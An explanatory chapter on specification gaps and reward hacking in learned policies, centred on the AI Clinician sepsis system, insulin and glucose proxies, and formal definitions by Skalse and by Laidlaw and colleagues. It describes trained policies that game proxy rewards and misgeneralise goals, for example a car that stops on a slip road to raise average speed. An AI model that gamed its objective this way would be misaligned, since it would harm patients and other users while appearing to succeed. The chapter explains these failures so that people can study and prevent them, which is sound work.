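# Specification gaps and alignment failures in learned policies for safety-critical domains

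## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

A learned policy is a decision rule that a computer derives from data or from trial and error. It maps the available measurements of a situation to an action, such as how much of a drug to give a patient over the next few hours or whether a car should brake. Designers write a specification, which is an explicit statement of the task. It usually includes a number called the reward, and an algorithm searches for the rule that makes the reward as large as possible over time. Sometimes the resulting policy behaves in ways that its designers and users did not want, which is an alignment failure. The cause may be a specification gap, a difference between what people wanted and what they wrote down. It may also be a fault in the code or the data, or training that produced a policy that did not meet the specification.

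The AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis in intensive care, is a good first example because its makers published its design and code. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the treatments the system selected had a higher estimated value than those of human clinicians. The makers presented the system, now of historical interest, as a proof of concept. A few months later, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) said it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend drug doses directly to patients.

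### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) cites data published in 2020 that put the worldwide toll at 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths, a fifth of all deaths. Antimicrobial drugs treat the infection. Meanwhile, the patient's blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls, and the organs may get too little blood.

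Doctors raise blood pressure in two main ways. They can give fluid through a vein to add volume to the circulation, or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Too much of either is harmful. Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023), who ran a large American trial of the two approaches, report that fluid can collect in the lungs and other organs and dilute the blood's clotting factors, while vasopressors can deprive tissue of blood, strain the heart and disturb its rhythm. Most patients in shock get some of each. It is difficult to decide how much of each to give and when, and doctors must decide again every few hours as the patient's condition changes.

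Guidelines only partly settle how to treat sepsis with fluid and vasopressors. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), published by the Society of Critical Care Medicine, suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person. It suggests vasopressors next if blood pressure stays low. It rates the evidence for giving fluid before vasopressors as very low certainty. For patients whose organs still get too little blood after the initial fluid, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid.

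Physicians differ considerably in the treatments they choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 228 American critical care physicians were given six written cases. Without computer advice, the physicians chose between them an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. The researchers had picked complex cases, and routine ones would presumably produce less disagreement. But such disagreement is what makes learning from records plausible, because when similar patients have received different treatments, an algorithm can compare how they fared.

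### State, action, reward, return and policy

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the sequence of decisions that earns the most reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard terms, and *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) gives the clinical counterpart of each.

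A *state* describes the situation at one moment; for a patient, it includes age, vital signs and laboratory results. An *action* is what the decision-maker does next, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The *reward* is a number assigned after each step, and it is high when things have gone well by the designers' definition. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Many policies assign just one action to each state.

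A single reward is a poor guide to a single decision, because treatment at noon may matter only days later. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the *discounted return*, the sum of all the rewards from now to the end, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The AI Clinician used a γ of 0.99. For a patient who survives and whose record has 18 steps, every reward is zero except the last, which is +100, so the return from the first step is 0.99¹⁷ × 100, or about 84. With a γ of 0.9, it would have been about 17, and early decisions would have received little credit for the patient's eventual survival.

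A patient's return is uncertain in advance, so the algorithm maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. If survival counts +100 and death −100, then without discounting, a patient with an 80% chance of survival has an expected return of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. With these rewards, raising the expected return means raising the chance of survival.

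### The design of the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues built the policy from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis at one teaching hospital in Boston. The records came from a public database covering 2001 to 2012. For each admission, they took up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided the data into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables, including demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and fluid balance. When a step contained several measurements of the same variable, they averaged some variables, such as heart rate, and added up others, such as urine output.

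Forty-eight variables have far more possible combinations of values than any database could contain. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to sort all the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar records. Each group is one state, and two further states represent discharge and death. The policy does not distinguish between patients in the same state, and a patient's earlier history affects its recommendations only to the extent that the 48 variables reflect it.

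Each action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. Level 1 means none of that treatment, and levels 2 to 5 divide the doses that clinicians had given into quarters. For fluid, level 2 means up to 50 millilitres over four hours, and level 5 means more than 530.

The reward depends only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, with +100 at the end of the record for a patient who was alive and −100 for one who had died. Blood pressure is not part of the reward, although doctors watch it closely when treating septic shock. Komorowski and colleagues defended this choice in their 2019 follow-up, arguing that survival is what matters to patients and that trials had shown that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. They also conceded that grouping the data into four-hour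 blocks is "quite coarse", a compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change. The newer system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested still uses four-hour blocks and chooses from a grid of fluid and vasopressor plans, but it has twelve plans instead of the AI Clinician's 25.

With the states, actions and reward fixed, the rest is counting and arithmetic. The software went through the training records and counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. If clinicians had taken some action 40 times in a given state, and 30 of those patients were in state 88 four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 0.75. The value of taking action a in state s is then

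Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, T is the probability of arriving there, R is the reward on arrival and V is the expected return from there onwards. The algorithm started from a random policy and worked out the value of every state under it. It then switched each state to whichever action had the highest Q, recalculated the values, and repeated the cycle until nothing changed.

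The researchers left out patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life and their decisions would have produced spurious recommendations. They also dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. Even so, the policy could recommend uncommon treatments. By the figures in the 2019 follow-up, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

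The researchers repeated the whole procedure 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest cautious estimate of its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. This second database did not record survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead.

### Why the learning happens offline

A program can learn a game by trying moves and starting again millions of times, but it can't learn to treat patients this way. Riachi and colleagues call it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients. Clinical policies therefore come from *offline reinforcement learning*, which means learning from records of past decisions without trying any actions out. The algorithm can learn only from the treatments those records contain. If no doctor ever withheld vasopressors from a certain kind of patient, the records cannot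 show what would have happened.

The *behaviour policy* is the decision-making that produced the records. In a hospital, this is the combined habits of all the clinicians who treated those patients. It need not be good or even consistent. An algorithm can in principle learn a better policy from the records, as long as the better choices appear in them often enough.

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates, from those same records, how patients would have fared under a different policy. The method used for the AI Clinician gives most weight to cases in which clinicians happened to do what the new policy recommends, so it becomes unreliable when there are few such cases.

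These restrictions arise because medicine is a safety-critical domain. A domain is *safety-critical* when a wrong decision can injure or kill people and no later decision can reverse the injury, so a learner cannot explore by making mistakes. Intensive care and driving both fit this definition. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) compares the two fields and treats physical harm as the basis of safety assurance. It also distinguishes autonomous systems from advisory systems, where a person carries out the recommendation. The AI Clinician was meant to be advisory. Having a person carry out the recommendation helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. When Sivaraman and colleagues showed physicians a single recommended treatment, the physicians moved towards it, and the shift was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, although many did turn weak advice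 into a better plan of their own.

### More vasopressor, less fluid

Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% that the AI Clinician would have recommended. When the vasopressor dose given differed from the recommended dose, it was lower in 75% of cases. When fluid doses differed, they were above the recommendation about as often as below it, but on average the policy recommended less fluid than patients received.

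Komorowski and colleagues took this as support for giving low-dose vasopressors early, which may avoid giving patients too much fluid. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5 and that of the clinicians' decisions at 56.9. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended. This last finding is weaker than it looks, because patients well enough to need no vasopressor count as a match whenever the policy also recommends none, and these patients die less often regardless of what the policy recommends.

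Two randomised trials have since compared the broad strategies. Shapiro and colleagues assigned 1,563 patients either to less fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid first. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 4.4 percentage points in favour of less fluid to 2.6 points against it. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in 1,000 patients with septic shock. The median patient in both groups spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Doctors reported fluid on the lungs in 0.6% of patients given early vasopressors and 5.0% of the other group, but they knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have influenced their reports.

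If more vasopressor and less fluid were much better for nearly everyone, these trials should have shown it. But they do not settle whether the AI Clinician's policy is right, because both trials applied one strategy to a whole group for about a day, while the learned policy varies its recommendations with the patient's state over as much as three days. The policy could be right about which patients need vasopressors sooner even if giving them sooner to everyone makes no difference on average.

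The policy tended to recommend more vasopressor and less fluid than patients had received. Experienced physicians disagree about this balance, and large trials have not clearly favored either approach. The algorithm may have learned a pattern from 17,083 admissions that doctors at the bedside had missed, or the recommendation may come from a flaw in the reward, the data or the code. What evidence would show which explanation is right?

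## The gap between what is intended, what is specified and what is learned

Whether a recommendation is a mistake depends on the goal, and the AI Clinician has at least two. Its makers wanted to treat sepsis well, but they specified a reward for survival at 90 days. A *specification gap* is the difference between the intended goal, including whatever designers and users want but never wrote down, and the specification from which the algorithm builds the policy.

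Nearly every written task has a gap of this kind, but many of these gaps are harmless. Thinking of a goal as a ranking of policies helps to show which ones matter. If doctors could compare any two policies and say which they would rather use on their patients, their judgements would rank the policies. The specification also ranks them, by expected return. An objective is *misspecified* when it ranks some unacceptable behaviour above acceptable behaviour. This picture is idealised, since the physicians who faced Sivaraman and colleagues' six cases chose very different treatments and may not share a single ranking, but they would all reject many of the same treatments.

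### Where the gap comes from

Burton and colleagues say a system has a *semantic gap* when people's intentions for it, which are often implicit and ambiguous, are more varied than its explicit specification. They trace the gap to three causes, all of which they find in the AI Clinician: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

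The environment is a hospital, where new treatments, bacteria and viruses keep appearing and patients arrive after very different earlier care. Doctors disagree about best practice. The bedside nurse controls the drips and has some authority over them, so patients do not always receive what the doctor advised. No designer could list all these circumstances in advance.

The AI Clinician works only from the electronic record, whereas a doctor also examines the patient and may see fluid overload even when the recorded numbers seem to justify giving more fluid. Doctors also tend to change fluids and vasopressors gradually, which may be good for patients. The AI Clinician makes a new treatment choice every four hours, and its reward contains no penalty for abrupt changes. Burton and colleagues point out that its designers would have had to program in a preference for gradual changes.

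Transferring a decision to software widens the gap because a human decision-maker supplies much of the specification without anyone writing it down. A hospital does not need to tell a consultant to consider the patient's history, but when software makes the recommendation, someone has to specify such things. The AI Clinician was meant only to advise, but Burton and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. Doctors gain little from the advice if they first work out their own answer, and they hand over the decision if they accept the advice without question. This slightly oversimplifies the choice, since many of the physicians Sivaraman and colleagues studied did something in between.

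Developers can narrow the gap by giving a system a narrower task, as the AI Clinician's developers did, but this also limits how much good the system can do. Machine learning allows an algorithm to learn behaviour that nobody could spell out as rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that the difficulty then lies in showing that the learned behaviour matches what people intended.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

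The semantic gap is the difference between what is intended and what the written specification states. A trained system adds a third element, its actual behaviour, which may match neither. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed distinguishing these three levels in 2018, and Rudner and Toner (2021) explain them in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* using the example of a robot that carries a mug.

The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designers' wishes. For a robot that moves a mug, this would be to move it within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The *design specification* is what the designers build in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does in use.

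If the robot breaks the mug, its behaviour departs from the ideal, but the broken mug alone does not show why. The formula may have no term for breakage, which would be a specification gap between ideal and design. Or the formula may penalise breakage heavily and the robot breaks mugs anyway. The fault then lies between design and behaviour, and could be a programming error, too little training, or training in a room where all the mugs were plastic. Similarly, the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors is part of its revealed specification, but does not by itself show the cause.

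Researchers can cleanly separate specification problems from robustness problems when they write the ideal specification themselves. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes small test worlds in which the learner receives a reward while a hidden score measures the behaviour the researchers want. The problem is one of specification if the reward and the score differ, and one of robustness if they agree but the learner still does badly. Hospitals have no such score, so they cannot separate the two problems this way.

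### When a different reward does no harm

A reward can differ from the intended goal in every number and still lead to exactly the same policy. Suppose designers replace the reward R at every step with aR + b, where a is positive. If every course of treatment lasts n steps, each policy's expected return changes from J to

aJ + b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change their order. The AI Clinician's reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, so without discounting, two policies with survival rates of 80% and 70% score 60 and 40. If survival counted 1 and death 0, they would score 0.8 and 0.7. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *equivalent* when they put all the policies under consideration in the same order.

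Adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless only if every policy receives the same total from it. Intensive care records end at different times, so a bonus of 1 for every four-hour step would favour policies that keep patients in intensive care longer.

### A price that favours the most harmful policy

Other differences change how policies rank. An example with invented numbers compares three policies for giving insulin. The intended goal is to keep patients out of hospital, and the specification is to minimise cost, defined as the price of the insulin plus the price of an admission multiplied by its probability.

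| Policy | Insulin cost | Risk of admission | Total cost, admission priced at 20 | Total cost, admission priced at 39 | Total cost, admission priced at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 3 | 2% | 3.40 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Reduced dose | 2 | 5% | 3.00 | 3.95 | 4.50 |
| No insulin | 0 | 10% | 2.00 | 3.90 | 5.00 |

When a hospital admission is priced at 20, the cheapest policy is to give no insulin, although this sends five times as many patients to hospital as the full dose. The algorithm correctly found the cheapest policy, which is what its designers asked for.

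The full dose becomes cheaper than no insulin when 3 + 0.02p < 0.10p, where p is the price of an admission, so when p is above 37.5. The reduced dose is never the cheapest of the three, so at that point the chosen policy switches directly from no insulin, the most harmful option, to the full dose, the safest. A designer who set the price at 37 would get no warning that a slightly higher price would change the policy. Accurate accounting would not solve the problem, because even if an admission costs the hospital exactly 20, the specification still omits the harm to the patient.

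### Formal definitions of reward hacking

In the insulin example, cost is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the goal, though this is hard to define precisely.

Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions over a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward, which expresses the intended goal, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

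J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. Otherwise, it is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it scores some unequal outcomes as equal but never reverses the owner's ranking of any two. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

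By this standard, the insulin proxy is still hackable when an admission is priced at 39. The full dose correctly costs the least, but giving no insulin costs less than the reduced dose. A price of 50 puts all three policies in the right order, but the proxy is still hackable if the clinic may also choose among them at random. Giving 55% of patients the full dose and 45% no insulin costs 4.45 on average, less than the 4.50 for the reduced dose, but the risk of admission is 5.6% instead of 5%. However high the price of an admission, some mixture of full doses and no insulin costs less than the reduced dose and sends more patients to hospital.

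Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case in which one of the two rewards scores all policies the same. With a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. They call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every reversal between the two rankings equally, including those involving behaviour that would serve the true goal very well but that training on the proxy would never produce. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. A learner therefore will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy.

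Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that describes what goes wrong in practice. They start from how people choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind, and within that pattern the proxy and the goal rise and fall together. Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary pattern the *base policy*. They then consider its *occupancy measure*, written μ, which is the share of time the policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. A proxy R̃ is *r-correlated* with the true reward R if

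r = E[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] > 0

where E is the average over the states and actions that the base policy visits, J is the base policy's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The requirement excludes absurd cases, such as a "proxy" equal to the true reward with its sign reversed, which nobody would pick in good faith.

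The base policy also supplies a threshold. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, has a lower true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Suppose the clinic now gives the reduced dose, and cost and health are correlated under that policy. If an admission is priced at 20, optimisation raises the risk of admission from 5% to 10%, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. At a price of 39, optimisation lowers the risk to 2%, which is not reward hacking by that definition, although Skalse and colleagues would still class the proxy as hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition in one of its proofs and describes it as the less strict of the two. It may be too lenient, because if the base policy is poor, a learned policy can fall far short of the intended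 goal without counting as reward hacking.

### The glucose and pandemic experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five simulated environments, two of which concern health. In one, the policy sets insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. In the other, the policy sets the level of restrictions on a population as COVID-19 spreads, and the proxy leaves out the political drawbacks of some decisions.

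Under the base policies, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in both simulators. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy alone, the true reward fell from −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000 in the glucose simulator, and from −12.26 to −29.57 in the pandemic simulator. More negative scores mean more harm. The trained policies had found situations that the base policies almost never entered, and in those situations the proxy no longer tracked the true reward.

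### Why better learners can do worse

A weak learner may never find the harmful behaviour that a flawed reward favours, so the flaw can stay hidden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as learners improve. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators: road traffic, the COVID-19 pandemic, glucose control and an Atari game. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes and scored the resulting policies on the true goal. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

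In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true goal while doing better on the proxy. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because past a certain size the networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. One policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could move faster, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

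Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by type of flaw. A proxy may contain the right quantities with the wrong weights, as in the insulin example. It may measure the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of journey time. Or it may measure the right quantity in only part of the system, such as one stretch of road. Wrong weights lowered the true score in one of four cases, and wrong quantities lowered it in three of four. The only proxy with too narrow a scope also lowered it. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a badly chosen measure is a bigger worry than a slightly wrong weight.

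Forms of capability other than size also mattered. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same and lowered the true one. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true score fell slightly. Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the goal would have given little protection, because Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, often a strong one, and reward hacking still happened.

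How alarming these results are depends on which goal one accepts as the true one. In the pandemic simulator, the larger network tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It failed only because the researchers' goal included the political damage from acting before the public could see many people falling ill. Some health officials would prefer that policy. In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and low total cost to a patient who struggles to pay as the true goal, the reverse of Laidlaw and colleagues. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk further, but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a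 failure, though it would presumably be a success under Laidlaw and colleagues' goal.

The experiments are also several years old, and the pattern has exceptions. In the Atari game, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the goal. Still, the five failures show that a policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that its reward is well specified, because a stronger learner with the same reward may behave differently.

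### Keeping the learned policy close to a trusted one

If trouble starts when a policy enters unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to discourage it from going there. Pan and colleagues compared policies with a trusted one in order to detect the bad ones. Laidlaw and colleagues use the comparison during training, and choose the policy that maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π, μ_base), with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²)

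The first term is the proxy score. The second is a penalty that grows as the new policy's occupancy measure, μ_π, moves away from the base policy's. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the squared difference between the two occupancies, divided by the base policy's occupancy and summed over every combination of state and action. The division gives more weight to differences in situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the base policy lets a patient's glucose run dangerously high 1% of the time. A new policy that does so 10% of the time has a χ² of about 0.8, and one that does so 50% of the time, about 24.

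The weight λ depends on how much the designers trust the proxy. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.95 when the correlation is 0.3 and 0.44 when it is 0.9, so the policy can stray further when the proxy is better. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the true reward also improves whenever the proxy's improvement, measured in standard deviations, exceeds the corresponding penalty.

Their penalty compares the situations that two policies reach, whereas the usual method, common in training language models, compares the actions they choose. The difference is large in the glucose simulator. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each five-minute step chooses almost the same actions, but the shortfall accumulates until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward for the best variant of each method.

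| Policy | Glucose control | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72,600 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599,000 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, with actions kept close to the base policy's | −73,400 | −12.20 |
| Trained on the proxy, with visited situations kept close to the base policy's | −47,600 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43,400 | −2.65 |

Keeping the policy's actions close to those of the base policy prevented the collapse but gave almost no improvement. Keeping the situations it visited close to those the base policy visited achieved 86% of the possible improvement for glucose but only 21% for the pandemic. It seems that when the proxy leaves out something important, this approach can make a policy safe without making it very good.

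These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which nobody can do when the true reward is unknown. The formula for λ does not help much, since it depends on r, the correlation with that same unknown reward. The guarantee also fails if the new policy enters any situation that the base policy never visits. Even when the guarantee holds, it means only that the new policy will be no worse than the base policy, so if the base policy represents what clinicians do now, their shared mistakes may well persist.

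Policies learned from patient records pose a further difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues' learners could try out actions in a simulator, and only the reward was in doubt. A system like the AI Clinician also has a doubtful reward, but it cannot try out actions. Komorowski and colleagues excluded rare transitions, which keeps the policy closer to what doctors had done, but distrust of the reward was not their reason for doing so.

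Because the true reward is unknown, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the trusted policy. They train the policy to make its lowest score under any of these reward functions as high as possible.

In the glucose simulator, the worst-case score was −27.5 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method and −1.7 for the new one, on a scale where the trusted policy scores zero. The older method uses a second neural network to estimate how far the policy has strayed from the trusted one, and Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too little training. Training it for longer, with no other change, raised the score to −8.8, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the new method's gain. In their tests in the pandemic simulator, the new method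 scored 1.25 on the true reward and the older method scored −1.04. The older method therefore did worse than the trusted policy, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own threshold. In the traffic simulator, the new method's caution lowered its true score to 12.7, compared with 16.9 for the older method.

The new method's worst-case scores are still negative, so it does not guarantee that a policy will do at least as well as the trusted one under every reward that might be the true one. Liu and colleagues also still have to choose a value for the correlation, and they say there is no principled way to do so.

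Liu and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the level of restrictions. In the pandemic simulator, this version had a worst-case score of 0.65, better than the trusted policy, as long as the true reward used only the features in the proxy. When the true reward could also include political cost, which the proxy omits, the worst case fell to −0.17. They did not try this version on glucose control. The glucose simulator offers many measures of a patient's health, and they explain that without medical expertise it is hard to tell which combination a good reward should contain.

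## Telling a wrong objective from a faulty implementation

Keeping a policy close to a trusted one, or training it against the worst plausible reward, helps when the reward is wrong. But a policy can harm patients even when its reward is correct. Suppose a learned policy recommends a high dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is only slightly low, and the doctors who review the case agree that the dose is dangerous. At least five faults could have caused this recommendation, and rewriting the reward would fix only one of them.

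### Five causes of one bad dose

The objective may be wrong. If designers reward the policy only for each hour that blood pressure stays above a target, it gets more reward for a high dose than for a cautious one. The algorithm is then working correctly when it learns to give high doses.

The code may not compute the objective that the designers specified. For example, they may have specified +100 for survival and −100 for death, but a programmer misread a column in which 1 meant "died" and rewarded death instead. This is an *implementation defect*, an error in code, data processing or integration that makes the system differ from its specification.

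The data may misrepresent the doctor's decision. The algorithm learns from a table that should show what the doctor knew, what the doctor did and what happened next. If the table pairs each vasopressor dose with blood pressure readings from after the drug had worked, doctors will appear to have given the drug to patients with healthy blood pressure. Sepsis researchers have made similar time-indexing errors.

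Optimisation may be incomplete even when the reward, code and data are all sound. The algorithm then stops at a policy that scores well below the best one available, perhaps because training was too short or explored too little.

The last cause is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy trained on a correct reward pursues a wrong goal in new situations. Suppose nearly all the patients in the training records whose blood pressure returned to normal survived. A policy rewarded for survival might learn to pursue normal blood pressure instead. Doctors sometimes deliberately keep a bleeding patient's blood pressure low until a surgeon stops the bleeding. The policy would skilfully raise such a patient's blood pressure and make the bleeding worse.

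### An order for the checks

Checking the objective first makes sense because the result determines whether better training will help or do more harm. The reviewer describes the bad behaviour and the intended behaviour as two courses of treatment, then calculates the return of each by hand from the objective as written, without running the developers' code. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the objective is wrong.

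A tie also counts against the objective, because maximizing it then does not favor the behavior people wanted. The AI Clinician's reward has no penalty for abrupt changes in dose, so it produces a tie whenever those changes do not affect survival.

The comparison is usually harder in medicine because a dose changes the probability of survival. The reviewer therefore has to compare expected returns, and doctors who disagree about the dose's effect will disagree about which behaviour scores higher.

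If the intended behaviour scores higher, the reviewer next checks the code by calculating a few cases by hand and comparing them with the program's output. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survivor's 18-step record has a return of 84.3 from the first step. If the program gives 83.5, it has probably attached the reward one step late. If it gives 100, it has left out the discounting, and if it gives −84.3, it has swapped survival and death. An average over thousands of admissions could easily hide the first two errors.

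To check the data, the reviewer takes some patients' original charts and rebuilds the rows that the algorithm learned from. The reviewer asks whether a doctor at the bedside would have had those numbers at that moment, and whether the patient actually received the recorded dose.

The reviewer then checks how close the policy comes to the best possible score. This is easy for the AI Clinician, which has so few states and actions that its algorithm finds the exact best policy, given the transition probabilities counted from the records. Incomplete optimisation therefore cannot explain why the system recommended so much vasopressor. The cause could still be the reward, the code or the data, or the recommendation could be right.

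Nobody can compute the best policy for most neural networks, so developers have to train for longer, explore more or restart from different random values, and see what changes. If the bad behaviour fades as the score rises, training was incomplete. The objective is more likely the cause if the bad behaviour increases with the score, as it did with Pan and colleagues' larger networks. People can easily confuse incomplete training with a wrong objective, as the undertrained network in Liu and colleagues' comparison shows.

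It makes sense to look for goal misgeneralisation only after the earlier steps, by checking whether the system behaves well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere. Reviewers should also finish the sequence after finding one fault, because a system can easily have several.

### The pit that pays

A small maze shows how two faults can produce the same behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which a learner moves around a five-by-five grid. The learner earns +10 for reaching the goal in the corner opposite the start and −10 for falling into either of two pits. Both end the episode, and every other step earns −0.1. The learner builds a table of the value of each move by trial and error. It moves in a random direction 30% of the time and otherwise takes the move with the highest value so far.

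Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5 and trained the learner for 600 episodes, ten times, with different random choices each time. It headed for a pit in all ten runs. It did the same in all ten runs with a pit reward of +20, so someone watching the grid could not tell the two experiments apart.

The arithmetic separates them. The goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four. With the tool's discount factor of 0.95, walking straight to the goal returns

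10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

Walking straight into a pit that pays R returns

R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

When the pit's reward R is 20, this return is 16.86, far more than the goal's. The learner has found the best policy for a bad objective, and more training would only make it fall into the pit more reliably. When R is 5, the return is 4.00, which is less than the goal's, so the learner has failed even by the reward it received. The two returns are equal when R is 7.774, and seeking the pit is optimal only above that value.

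The learner gets less reward at +5 because the pit is closer and ends the episode. Every training episode ended in a pit, so it never learned the goal's value. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits having first misread it as reward hacking.

That verdict is slightly too simple. The same learner reaches the goal when the pit carries a penalty of 10, so the edited reward did cause the failure, by placing a tempting reward near the start. The reward of +5 also misranks some behaviour. A learner that wanders for sixteen steps before reaching the goal gets 3.56, less than the 4.00 for falling into the pit. The reward ranks the right policy highest but ranks an adequate policy below a bad one, which makes the objective misspecified by the strict definition. Either better exploration or restoring the penalty would fix the behaviour, though a careful designer would do both.

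The discount factor is also part of the objective, though it can look like a technical setting. With a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold for Jueng's learner would have been 0.44 instead of 7.774, because the distant goal would have been worth almost nothing. Heading for a pit with a reward of 5 would then have been optimal. Without discounting, the threshold would have been 9.6.

### The wrong lesson from the right reward

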